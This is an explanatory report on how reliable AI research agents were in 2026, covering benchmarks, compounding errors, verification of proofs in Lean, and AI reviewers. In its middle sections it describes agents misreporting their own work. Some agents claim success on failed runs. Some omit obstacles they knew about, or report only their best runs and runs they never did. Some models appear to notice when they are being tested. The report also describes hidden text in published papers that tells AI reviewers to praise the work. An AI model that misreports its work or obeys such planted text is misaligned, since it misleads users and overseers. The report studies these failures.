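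The agents found some serious mistakes themselves. They had built a program to produce lower bounds for optimization problems, along with evidence that a second program could check, and reported success on 269 of 289 test problems. An agent later audited the work and found that the second program had accepted invalid steps. After repairs, only 188 of the original bounds passed, and a new run reached 203. None of the rejected bounds turned out to be false, but the evidence for them was inadequate. It is reassuring that the agents caught this problem, but that doesn't show how many others they missed.

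### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because tasks provide different kinds of feedback. In ScientistTwo's projects, a program computes a score after every change, so an agent can try many bad ideas with little effort and keep the one that works. Work on a theorem has no running score, but a proof can be checked line by line, and a computer may be able to find a counterexample to a false statement.

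An agent gets much less help with an open empirical question. In the project on detecting shifted data, each failed experiment could have meant that the idea was wrong, the dataset was too small, or the test was badly designed. The agent had to work out which, and it usually concluded that the idea was wrong. The question about minimum wages and employment poses a similar problem, because software can compute an estimate and its standard error but not whether two states are similar enough to compare.

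Freedom to choose the problem also matters. The Purdue agents could abandon a conjecture they couldn't prove and write about one they could, whereas Lee and colleagues' agents had to answer the scientist's question. Someone who needs a particular answer may therefore find a prolific swarm less useful than its output suggests.

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, gave similar freedom to an agent using GPT-6.1 Sol. The agent chose a question about a social problem that it could study with public data, did the work on a laptop, and wrote the paper. All five runs produced a complete paper, and outside AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near the level of a workshop, which is usually easier to get into than a main conference. No human experts graded them. Fujimura reported every run, which avoids the usual problem of hidden failures, but decided to count the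 first run only after seeing three later results.

The type of task can't fully explain why the results differ. About half of the 15 problems in Lee and colleagues' test involve exploring an open question, but others require an improvement that a program could measure, and agents failed those too under the strict rule. The studies also judged success differently. Lee and colleagues required agents to satisfy every item on a long list, Kirgis and colleagues relied on experts who had already reached the answer themselves, and the favourable results for ScientistTwo and the Purdue swarms come from the people who built or ran them.

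Opus 4.8 wrote both the rejected papers and ScientistTwo's code, so the underlying model alone does not explain the difference in results. Gusev and Bernal Neira conclude from these two cases that a reported limit applies to a model together with the system around it. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed. Giving ScientistTwo the two open questions and having the same experts grade its papers would show whether the system or the task accounts for the difference.

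### How quickly the results go out of date

A benchmark called Terminal-Bench-Science shows how quickly the models are improving. Its 70 tasks come from researchers' own work and include analysing data, running simulations and proving theorems, and programs grade the results. Gusev and Bernal Neira list scores of 10% for Claude Opus 4.8, 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 53% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 65% for GPT-6 Astra. The last two are the developers' own figures. A later leaderboard, on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page, gives Fable 5.1 only 40% but GPT-6 Astra 68%. (Snorkel AI helps fund the benchmark.)

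The table sets the leaderboard's scores beside the results from Lee and colleagues.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Terminal-Bench-Science | Integrity passes, of 15 | Items passed on completeness and sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 10.5% | 0 | 60.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 21.4% | 0 | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 22.4% | 6 | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.0% | 0 | 66.8% |
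| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 68.1% | 11 | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 63.3% | 4 | 80.0% |

The best score on Terminal-Bench-Science rose from 10.5% to 68.1% between models released just over three months apart. Anyone who judged agents by Opus 4.8 in June would have badly underestimated what they could do in September.

Part of the rise may come from how the team chose the tasks. Terminal-Bench reports that reviewers rejected tasks the best systems already solved easily, and calibrated this release against Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Choosing tasks that particular models fail lowers those models' scores, so a new model with different weaknesses may score somewhat higher just because of the selection. This effect is unlikely to explain most of a jump from 30% to 68%.

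Skill and reliable reporting have not improved together. Opus 5 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench-Science, but none of its papers passed the integrity test, while six of Sol's did. Opus 5.5 scored close to GPT-6 Astra on the benchmark, but far fewer of its papers passed the integrity test. The companies may train their models differently for reliable reporting, or an OpenAI judge may favour papers by OpenAI models.

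Terminal-Bench-Science also leaves out the kind of work agents have done worst at. A program must be able to check each task's output, and contributors were asked not to submit open-ended tasks such as generating hypotheses. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent can carry out a well-specified analysis, but much weaker evidence that it can choose the right analysis for a question.

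The evidence on that second ability is already old. The newest model in the six-day studies was GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 22% on the benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but all three predate the models that produced the large jump.

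## Why are an agent's errors harder to catch than those of a single answer?

An agent can make a mistake at any of hundreds of steps, but the reader usually sees only the final report. Errors that crash the code tend to get fixed along the way, but those that produce a plausible wrong number tend to go unnoticed. The agent's summary is unreliable because agents often describe unfinished work as complete.

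### How small errors add up

Suppose a run has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent. The probabilities multiply, as they do for the items on a grading list, so the chance of finishing without an error is

pⁿ

An agent's errors compound because it works in many steps. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and takes 100 steps, the chance that it makes no errors is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A single answer from a model that is right 99% of the time has only a 1% chance of being wrong.

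If a check at every step catches 90% of errors and the agent corrects them, the chance of an uncorrected error at each step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of finishing all 100 steps without one rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Checking only the finished report is less useful. Even if that check also caught 90% of the faulty runs, it would reject 57% of all runs, and someone would have to find the fault in each or start again.

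Real runs often do better than the formula predicts. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) tested agents that had to pass results along a chain of tool calls. They succeeded 91.2% of the time with two calls, 87.5% with six and 85.0% with 14. If errors were independent, the two-call result would imply 76% at six calls and 52% at 14. Success fell to zero at 30 calls, but mainly because the agents used up their 128,000-token allowance.

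One reason for the slower decline is that agents can backtrack. A tool error, such as a crash or a missing file, produces a message, and the agent can then try something else. In *FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of scientific workflows, 94% of successful runs in one harness included at least one tool error, compared with 81% of failed runs.

Different workflows can also produce the same result. *Descriptive Execution of HPC Applications and Workflows* (2026) reports that an agent attempted a standard genetic analysis 21 times. Its workflows had from 3 to 11 steps, yet 19 attempts gave a usable result, and 95% of those matched the reference exactly. The analysis had a well-known procedure, though, so this is weaker evidence about research where the right procedure is unclear.

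Errors also cluster. With an average error rate of 1% per step, nine runs in ten could be error-free and the tenth wrong on 10% of its steps, whereas only 37% of runs would be error-free if errors were independent. But clustered errors can be harder to spot. If an agent mistakes weekly wages for hourly wages at the start of the minimum-wage project, all its later regressions use the wrong figures. Those regressions may agree closely, and the agent may report the agreement as a sign that the result is robust.

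### Right once and right every time

Even a single answer can be less dependable than a model's usual score suggests. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) had 18 models repeatedly answer 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants.

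The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged only 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). All five models got at least one right answer in every family of variants, so they mostly lacked consistency rather than ability.

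Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single try, but an agent that has to read the same kind of graph in 40 papers needs to be right every time. If its errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get four questions in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴).

These rates don't apply directly to research. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the test is harder for models than a random set of easy questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which matters more for an agent that reads graphs or microscope images than for one that runs regressions. The models also answered in a single turn, without tools that might have let them catch a mistake.

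### Errors that leave the paper looking finished

Some papers describe work that the agent never did. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from the test by Lee and colleagues, in which most submissions failed on integrity. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another claimed ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. Such claims are hard to catch because they are close to what happened, and a reader without the logs has no reason to doubt them.

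Leaked test data can make a method look better than it is. Suppose an agent builds a model to predict teenage employment, trains it on data up to 2019 and tests it on later years. If the agent also uses the later years to choose the model's settings, the test no longer measures how well the model predicts new data. The paper might still describe a proper split between training and test data. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which agents leaked test data when they had the opportunity, although the judge in Lee and colleagues' test almost never found such leaks.

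An agent can also try something many times and report only the best attempt. If identical training runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 will average about 1.9 points above the mean, even if the method is no better. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Most of the claimed improvement disappeared when the evaluator removed the effect of this selection.

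Sometimes an agent changes the task without saying so. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems, each made impossible by changing one fact. One problem described a beam whose left end must lift by 3.49 mm, but included a gauge reading that showed the end 2.84 mm lower. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

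GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 problems. Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject the problem in 12 of their 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected problem and still gave the status as "solved".

A person reading one of these single replies could have seen the note about the flaw. In an agent's run, the same reply might be one step of many, and a program that reads only the status would pass it on as solved. The wording of the status options also matters. When Yang and Wang offered "flawed" as a status and asked for the defect, three of the four models they retested rejected more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

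An agent can conclude more than its results support even when every number is right. It might correctly find that teenage employment fell in states that raised the minimum wage, then conclude that the increase caused the fall, although those states were also in a downturn. Comparing the paper with its logs would not reveal the error, and only someone who knew about the downturn would catch it. Kosmos was also least accurate when interpreting results.

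### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues made the most detailed study so far of wrong numbers in agents' papers. To find out whether the failures in Lee and colleagues' test were mostly fabrications, as many readers had assumed, they first broke down the AI judge's verdicts by criterion. Papers failed 52% of the checks on whether the text matched the code, 38% of those on whether numbers could be traced to a result, and only about 1% of those for overt cheating, such as writing a desired result directly into the code.

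The team took 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions and searched the agents' files for the source of each. After they removed 45 that were settings or extraction errors, 211 reported results remained. Of these, 158 had proper support, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to something else, and six did not appear in the files at all. The team had deliberately oversampled numbers that looked well supported. After correcting for this, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are real values in the wrong place.

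The table gives some of their examples.

| What the paper reported | What the number was |
|---|---|
| A score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The score of the method it was competing against |
| An error of 0.045 | A standard deviation from a different experiment |
| An average error over three runs | The error from one run, or a different measure of error |
| A cost multiplier of 1.57 | The 1.57 seconds that a step had taken |
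| A result of 0.1000 | A setting in a configuration file |

The obvious check, searching the agent's files for the reported value, accepted 87% to 95% of these unsupported numbers. An agent's files contain so many values that a coincidental match is likely. When the team altered numbers slightly so that they were certainly wrong, 88% still matched a value in the files.

The team therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It certifies a number only if the labels fit well enough and fit better than those of nearby values. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 had proper support. But it certifies only about a third of the properly supported numbers. Most of the numbers it left uncertified were also properly supported, so a failure to certify isn't evidence of an error.

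The program could process 99 papers. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5's papers averaged only 14%, even though the AI judge had rated their integrity about as highly as Sol's. The judge examined only two or three points about numbers in each paper. Opus 5.5 may report its main results correctly and be careless with the rest, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, and the program processed only eight of Opus 5.5's papers.

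They also had Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions, to see whether the original judge, GPT-6 Astra, had favoured OpenAI's agents. Opus 5.5 passed 12 on integrity, compared with six under GPT-6 Astra, so the number of papers that pass depends heavily on the judge. But Opus 5.5 also rated the OpenAI agents' papers the cleanest by a wide margin, so favouritism probably doesn't explain their lead.

The evidence that most wrong numbers are misplaced rather than invented is fairly good for this benchmark, but it rests on only 53 unsupported numbers, and both labellers were on the research team. When one of them relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the earlier labels, five labels changed, all towards "wrong source", so the true share of misplaced numbers could be higher. The finding also applies only to numbers, and not to invented work, such as a tenth run that a paper reports when the agent did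 nine.

Misplaced numbers look more like careless reporting than deception, which makes them easier to prevent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues think most of the misattribution they found would disappear if the agent's harness copied values directly from labelled result files into the paper. But a misplaced number can mislead a reader as much as an invented one, and it is harder to detect because anyone who searches the files will find the number there.

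### Failed runs that end with a claim of success

A user who can't check everything might reasonably start with the agent's own account of the run. Su and colleagues used their workflow benchmark to test how reliable that account is. They work at Apodex, which built one of the models tested. They gave agents 97 scientific tasks, each with fixed data and a list of required outputs. In one task, the agent had to measure wounds in 18 microscope images, compare how fast they closed in two groups, and deliver the code, two tables, two graphs and a report.

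The best agents fully completed only 20 of the 97 tasks, although they often came close. In electrochemistry and environmental science, the best average score was 94.9 out of 100, yet no agent fully completed a task.

Ten of the models ran in Claude Code, which gave 970 runs in the same harness. Of these, 849 failed, and 641 of the failures (75.5%) ended with a message that claimed completion. So did 90.1% of the 121 successful runs, or about 109. Altogether, about 750 runs ended with such a message, and the share of them that had succeeded was

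109 / 750 ≈ 14.5%

Among all 970 runs, 12.5% succeeded. Reading the closing message therefore raised the estimated chance of success by only two percentage points.

The strict pass mark explains some of these false claims. An agent that delivered everything except one label on a graph failed the task, and few people would call its closing message dishonest. Su and colleagues also identified claims of completion by their wording, so they may have counted some messages that went on to mention missing work. But 61% of runs that scored below 50 out of 100 still ended with a claim of completion. The strongest models tested were from the generation of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and newer ones may do better.

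Newer models don't always report problems more reliably, however. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls these "known obstacles", so the models had found the obstacles they failed to report.

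In the minimum-wage project, an agent might find that the payroll file for one state is missing and use a neighbouring state's figures instead. A reader can decide whether the substitution is acceptable only if the report mentions it, because the estimate itself looks like any other.

OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced these omissions. This is encouraging because changing instructions is much easier than retraining a model. But the instructions are part of Codex, so someone who runs the same model in a different harness may not benefit from them. Mowshowitz also relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. If it reports more carefully during tests, omissions could be more common in ordinary use than in the tests.

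Part of the cause may be how developers score models. Yang and Wang cite earlier work arguing that tests that count only right answers reward a model for answering rather than admitting that it can't. Even an honest summary will repeat a mistake the agent hasn't noticed, such as confusing weekly wages with hourly wages.

### What a full check involves

Checking an agent's paper thoroughly can take ten or more times as long as reading it. The 99 papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues processed contained 14,577 numbers with at least two significant digits, or about 147 per paper. At five minutes per number, tracing all the numbers in one paper would take about 12 hours. The checker would then know where the numbers came from, but not whether the experiments were sound or what the agent had tried and left out. Many systems also don't release the traces needed for these checks.

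| | A single answer | An agent's report |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden steps | Few: the model's reasoning and perhaps a search | Dozens to thousands: searches, code, failed attempts, and choices of data and method |
| Where errors enter | In the answer itself, through a wrong fact, a bad inference or a false citation | At any step, and again when the agent writes up the results |
| What the reader sees | The whole answer, before any later work depends on it | A finished report and a closing message, with the trace only if the system provides it |
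| Cost of a full check | Often minutes, to look up the claims and sources | Hours to weeks, to trace the numbers, rerun the code, look for discarded attempts and judge the design |

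## Can software or other AI systems do the checking?

Software can do much of the checking in mathematics, where a program can verify every step of a proof even if no person has read it. In other fields, AI systems can find real mistakes in research, and they seem to find more when they rerun the work than when they only read it. But AI reviewers often make the same mistakes as one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

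### Five kinds of check

A check is stronger when it leaves less for the reader to take on trust. Ding and colleagues rank formal proof highest, followed by executable tests and physical experiments, with human judgment and a model's opinion near the bottom.

| Check | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A precisely stated theorem follows from the axioms | The formal statement means what people intended, or the theorem is new or useful |
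| Executable test | The code gives the reported result, or works on the cases tested | The code was the right way to answer the question |
| Physical experiment | An effect occurred in the materials, cells or people tested | Why it occurred, or whether it would occur elsewhere |
| Human judgment | Someone who knows the field finds the argument and design sound | The expert missed nothing |
| Model opinion | The model finds no fault, or prefers this work to another | The work is correct |

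Some claims are better checked by experiment than by formal proof. For example, a proof can't show that a drug kills leukaemia cells, but an experiment can if someone interprets it correctly.

Experts can be wrong about work they have read closely. In February 2026, OpenAI released a model's written answers to ten mathematics problems from a challenge called First Proof. The company at first thought the answer to the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis (OpenAI, *first proof submissions*, 2026).

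A model's assessment of its own work can be even less reliable. The builders of ChemCrow, a 2023 system that gave GPT-4 chemistry tools, found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell its correct results from its flawed ones (cited by Ding and colleagues). Newer models are probably better at this, but a reader who relies on a model's self-assessment still has to trust the model.

### How a proof assistant works

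A proof assistant needs the definitions, the theorem and the proof written as code. In Lean, someone might define an even number as one that equals 2m for some whole number m, then state that the sum of two even numbers is even. To prove this, they would write the two numbers as 2j and 2k and show that their sum is twice j + k. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks that 2j + 2k equals 2(j + k), using only rules it has already verified. If an agent used j − k instead, the kernel would reject the proof, however convincing the agent's explanation.

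The kernel checks long proofs in the same way. Each step can use only the axioms, plus definitions and theorems that the kernel has already accepted. Compounding error is much less of a problem than in other long runs, because a single invalid step stops the proof. The check also doesn't depend on how the agent found the proof or how many attempts it abandoned.

A person can therefore rely on a proof that they couldn't have supervised. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a staff member with no mathematical training had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to the model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the points where a certain function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. This would give mathematicians very precise estimates of how the prime numbers are distributed.

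According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the model proved in that run that more than 66% of the zeros lie on the line, up from a previous best of about 42%. It didn't prove the hypothesis itself. Mathematicians then read and condensed the argument, and Lean checked a formal version, so the person who started the run didn't need to be able to judge the result.

A month later, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The agents produced a proof that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The run generated about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 100 billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 700 years to read them. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

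Until recently, this kind of translation was a major project. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, describes several earlier efforts to put important proofs into Lean, all of which needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details. Now that agents can do this work, people can ask for formal proofs of many more results.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim to a family of related functions. Alpöge describes months of joint work in which he chose the general approach and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

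There was no paper to referee. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof from an AI system:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
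- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the theorem as stated?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The statement was easy to trust because it predated the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have worded it to suit their argument. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how mathematicians added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent programs to confirm that the new theorem matched this statement.

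Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo worked through the other questions on his university's servers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled. A dishonest or careless author can add an axiom that assumes the result, but this proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. In case the kernel had a bug, Rubinstein also ran a second, independently written kernel, which checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems and found no errors.

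These checks were complete by 21 November, one day after the release. Rubinstein used Claude Code to run them, so an Anthropic model helped check an Anthropic proof. However, the verdict came from the kernels, the scripts are public, and others, including Andrew Sutherland at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, got the same result on their own machines. Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, though nobody could yet explain the whole argument.

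### When the formal statement isn't the claim

The kernel checks what the code states, which may differ from what people think it states. Suppose someone mistakenly defined an even number as one that equals m, rather than 2 × m, for some whole number m. Every whole number would then be even, and Lean would accept a proof that 3 is even. An agent trying to get a proof accepted could exploit such a definition without breaking any of Lean's rules.

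A subtler gap, between a theorem and its Lean proof, appeared in a preprint that OpenAI released on 24 November 2026. The preprint is about how fast a computer can multiply two n-by-n matrices, or square tables of numbers. The usual method takes about n³ steps, so doubling n multiplies the work by 8. The preprint concludes that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, in which case doubling n would multiply the work by only about 4.8. Its theorem covers methods that use division, but the Lean proof covers only methods that don't, as Torres (2026) notes in *Society of AI Scientists, GRH Polymath, literature tools benchmarked*.

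The gap affects only half of the result. Lean's check supports the claim that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable, because one method that reaches it without division is enough to prove that claim. The other half is the claim that no method can do better, which the Lean proof establishes only for methods that don't divide. This may be easy to repair, because Volker Strassen proved in 1973 that division gives no substantial advantage in calculations of this kind, at least for infinite number systems such as the real numbers. But Lean did not check that step, so someone else has to make sure Strassen's result applies.

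A formal proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued in October 2026 that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. The written argument can contain a mistake even if the theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse a step from the paper.

Comparing the formal statement with the intended claim is still far less work than reading the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to understand five theorem statements and the definitions behind them, instead of 17 million lines. Software can do part of this comparison if a trusted statement already exists, as when Lean's public leaderboard automatically compares each submitted proof with the original problem. For a new theorem, someone has to write that statement first.

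These checks are useful only if someone runs them. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematics papers. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, calls this a watershed for the field, but he also describes the papers as "atrociously written" and says that some are wrong. When Buzzard published his four questions in November, nobody had yet run the tests for the last two questions on many of the October results.

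### Turning the proof into something people can read

Mathematicians want to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true as well as that it is true, partly because the ideas may help with other problems. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three AI-assisted results from the same day by how well people have understood them. The proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow is readable. The proof about the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force has a clear strategy but still needs a proper write-up. The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis comes last because it existed only in Lean.

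Four days later, the mathematicians Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed GRH Polymath, an open online collaboration to produce a proof that people can read. They also want to coordinate the checking and simplification, sort out the related literature, and study the new mathematics in the proof.

Dehaye (2026) reports in *News from the front lines of AI disruption* that volunteers cut the original proof by about a fifth within days. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic working with Claude released a rewritten "readable edition" of 478,000 lines. Volunteers then merged more than 2,000 further changes, but two days later the proof was about as long as before. Dehaye thinks the effort is stuck and needs a new mathematical idea.

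Anthropic's group also released a compact edition of about 76,000 lines, which proves the same five theorems and passed checks by six kernels. It is less than a hundredth of the original length, but a short formal proof can be harder to follow than a longer one with its ideas spelled out.

People have also started writing explanations of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and locates the main difficulty in a single estimate about prime numbers. The rest of the proof derives the hypothesis from that estimate by better-understood methods. Rubinstein's own 265-page guide, which he wrote with three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to 13 other statements and proves none of them outright. The Lean proof is complete, so the theorem isn't in doubt, but a reader of the guide still has to take the hardest part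 on trust.

In a similar project, *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invite students, professors and enthusiasts to rewrite OpenAI's papers and fill in missing citations. In both cases, agents have produced correct mathematics faster than people can explain it.

### AI systems as reviewers

Most research can't go through a proof assistant, so developers often ask a language model to review it instead. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers planted one error in each of 13 computer science papers, and language models found seven. SPOT, a harder test from 2025, used 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. Models that read the papers found about 21% of them.

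Models have improved a lot since then. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted a different proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, written without AI by Alessandro Masullo. An expert had been examining the 940-page draft for months, and Vakil reported that it was looking good so far. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of different AI models. This is one case, and a model that flags many problems will sometimes be right, but the draft still had these problems after an expert had spent months examining it.

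A reviewer also needs the code behind a paper. The political scientist Carlisle Rainey describes an error that human reviewers routinely miss. A researcher intends to use a distribution with a variance of 2, but the software treats the 2 as a standard deviation, which makes the variance 4. The paper looks fine and the code runs, so a reviewer has to compare the two to notice the mistake. Rainey argues that agents can catch such errors, but an AI reviewer given only the paper would have no better chance than a person.

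A reviewer can use logs to catch a different kind of failure, such as a reported training run that never happened, by counting the runs. Checking whether the code follows the method in the paper is harder because the reviewer has to understand both. A single review score can hide this difference, so a good test of AI reviewers would report their success at each task separately.

A model may also favour its own output, though that probably doesn't explain GPT-6 Astra's high marks for OpenAI's agents. Even without this bias, a model can misjudge its own work by repeating the assumption that caused a mistake. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) therefore recommends a separate checking agent that can't see the first agent's reasoning and preferably runs on a different model.

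This precaution has limits. Yue Shen, who took part in a protein-design competition, gave his team's agents separate roles as coordinator, executor and reviewer. Torres reports that the reviewer helped but sometimes missed mistakes because the agents shared assumptions.

AI reviewers can also be manipulated by instructions hidden in a paper, a weakness that people mostly don't share. In November 2026, Retraction Watch, a site that tracks problems in published research, reported that the researcher Nick Brown had found hidden text in the figures of published papers with instructions for AI reviewers to give a positive assessment. This can work because a language model receives the paper and its user's instructions in the same input and may mistake text in the paper for instructions. Lean's kernel doesn't have this weakness because it only checks whether each step of a proof is valid.

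### Nine judges, about two votes

Adding more AI reviewers can help if they make different mistakes. If nine reviewers were each right two-thirds of the time and made mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right much more often than any one of them. But if they all misread the same passage, the majority will be wrong too.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far this reduces the value of a panel. Kohli, who works at Apple, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority answer of 100 people.

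The effective number of independent judges is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, r is 0 and all the judges count. If every judge is wrong on exactly the same items, r is 1 and the panel is worth one judge. In Kohli's test, r was 0.391, so

n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18

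Adding judges of the same kind would hardly help. The formula gives 2.5 for 100 judges and never exceeds 1/r, or about 2.6. For the same reason, more matches in Co-Scientist's tournament can't correct a bias in the model that judges them all.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs. It would have been right on about 94% if the judges' errors had been independent. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Unanimous agreement is therefore useful evidence, but independent judges of the same quality would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

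Kohli's measure may exaggerate the problem for sentences that people often disagreed about. Several models could share a reasonable interpretation that counted as an error because most people had chosen another. Judging pairs of sentences is also very different from reviewing a paper, but Kohli found a similar value, 2.0, when models had to pick the better of two responses.

Two later studies found the same pattern with other judges and tasks. *SynthAVE* (July 2026) found that 21 judges checking labels for online products were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51. In all three studies, the effective number of independent judges was less than half the actual number.

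Using models from different companies reduces shared errors somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation between errors was 0.53 for judges from the same family of models and 0.34 for judges from different families. By the formula, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 1.9 independent judges at the first correlation and 2.9 at the second. The panel in that study still did better than any single judge, so a mixed panel can be useful. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, the prompt or the random seed used in training didn't eliminate shared errors.

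So if nine AI reviewers approve the minimum-wage paper, a tenth will add very little. Rerunning the regressions from the original data would add more, because it could expose a mistake that all nine missed in the text.

### Agents that rerun published research

Agents can check people's work in this way too. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, released in April 2026, Princeton University physicist Huang had Claude Opus 4.6 try to reproduce 111 published physics papers. All of them used Quantum ESPRESSO, a program that calculates the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. For each paper, a new agent read the text, planned the calculations, ran them and compared the results, usually within two to four hours.

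The agents came within 5% of the published value for 75.8% of the 571 numerical claims they tested. They could decide which claims were feasible in the time available, so this rate may not apply to the harder calculations they left out.

Without being asked to criticize the papers, the agents raised substantive concerns about the methods in 47 of them, or 42%. In one case, an agent calculated a property of tungsten disulfide, a material only a few atoms thick, and got 429 units. The paper reported 571, and laboratory measurements lie between 400 and 410. The agent's result for a similar material was within 2% of the paper's, which suggests that the agent's method was sound and the paper's figure for tungsten disulfide was wrong.

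Of the 88 concerns, 85 arose only after the agent had run a calculation. Huang concludes that this kind of criticism comes from reproducing a paper rather than reading it. That is probably right for many numerical errors, but the comparison is biased towards reproduction. The agents had instructions to reproduce the papers, so they had little reason to write down doubts while reading. Journal reviewers had also probably already caught many of the errors that a reader could find.

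A concern isn't a confirmed error. Huang classified the concerns alone, after the runs ended. The agents checked the same 12 papers separately on two computers, and the kinds of concern they raised overlapped for seven of the papers.

Huang also tested one paper in much more depth, a 2016 study of very small transistors. People spent about a week with an agent getting the old simulation software to work. A second agent, which had not seen the journal's reviews, then listed 14 concerns, ten of which the human reviewers had not raised. The most important was that the paper had ignored the electrical resistance where the transistor meets its metal contacts. The agents calculated that the smallest transistor, 5 nanometres long, would need contacts with about a quarter of the lowest resistance anyone had measured in such a device, so the paper's main claim about that size looks doubtful.

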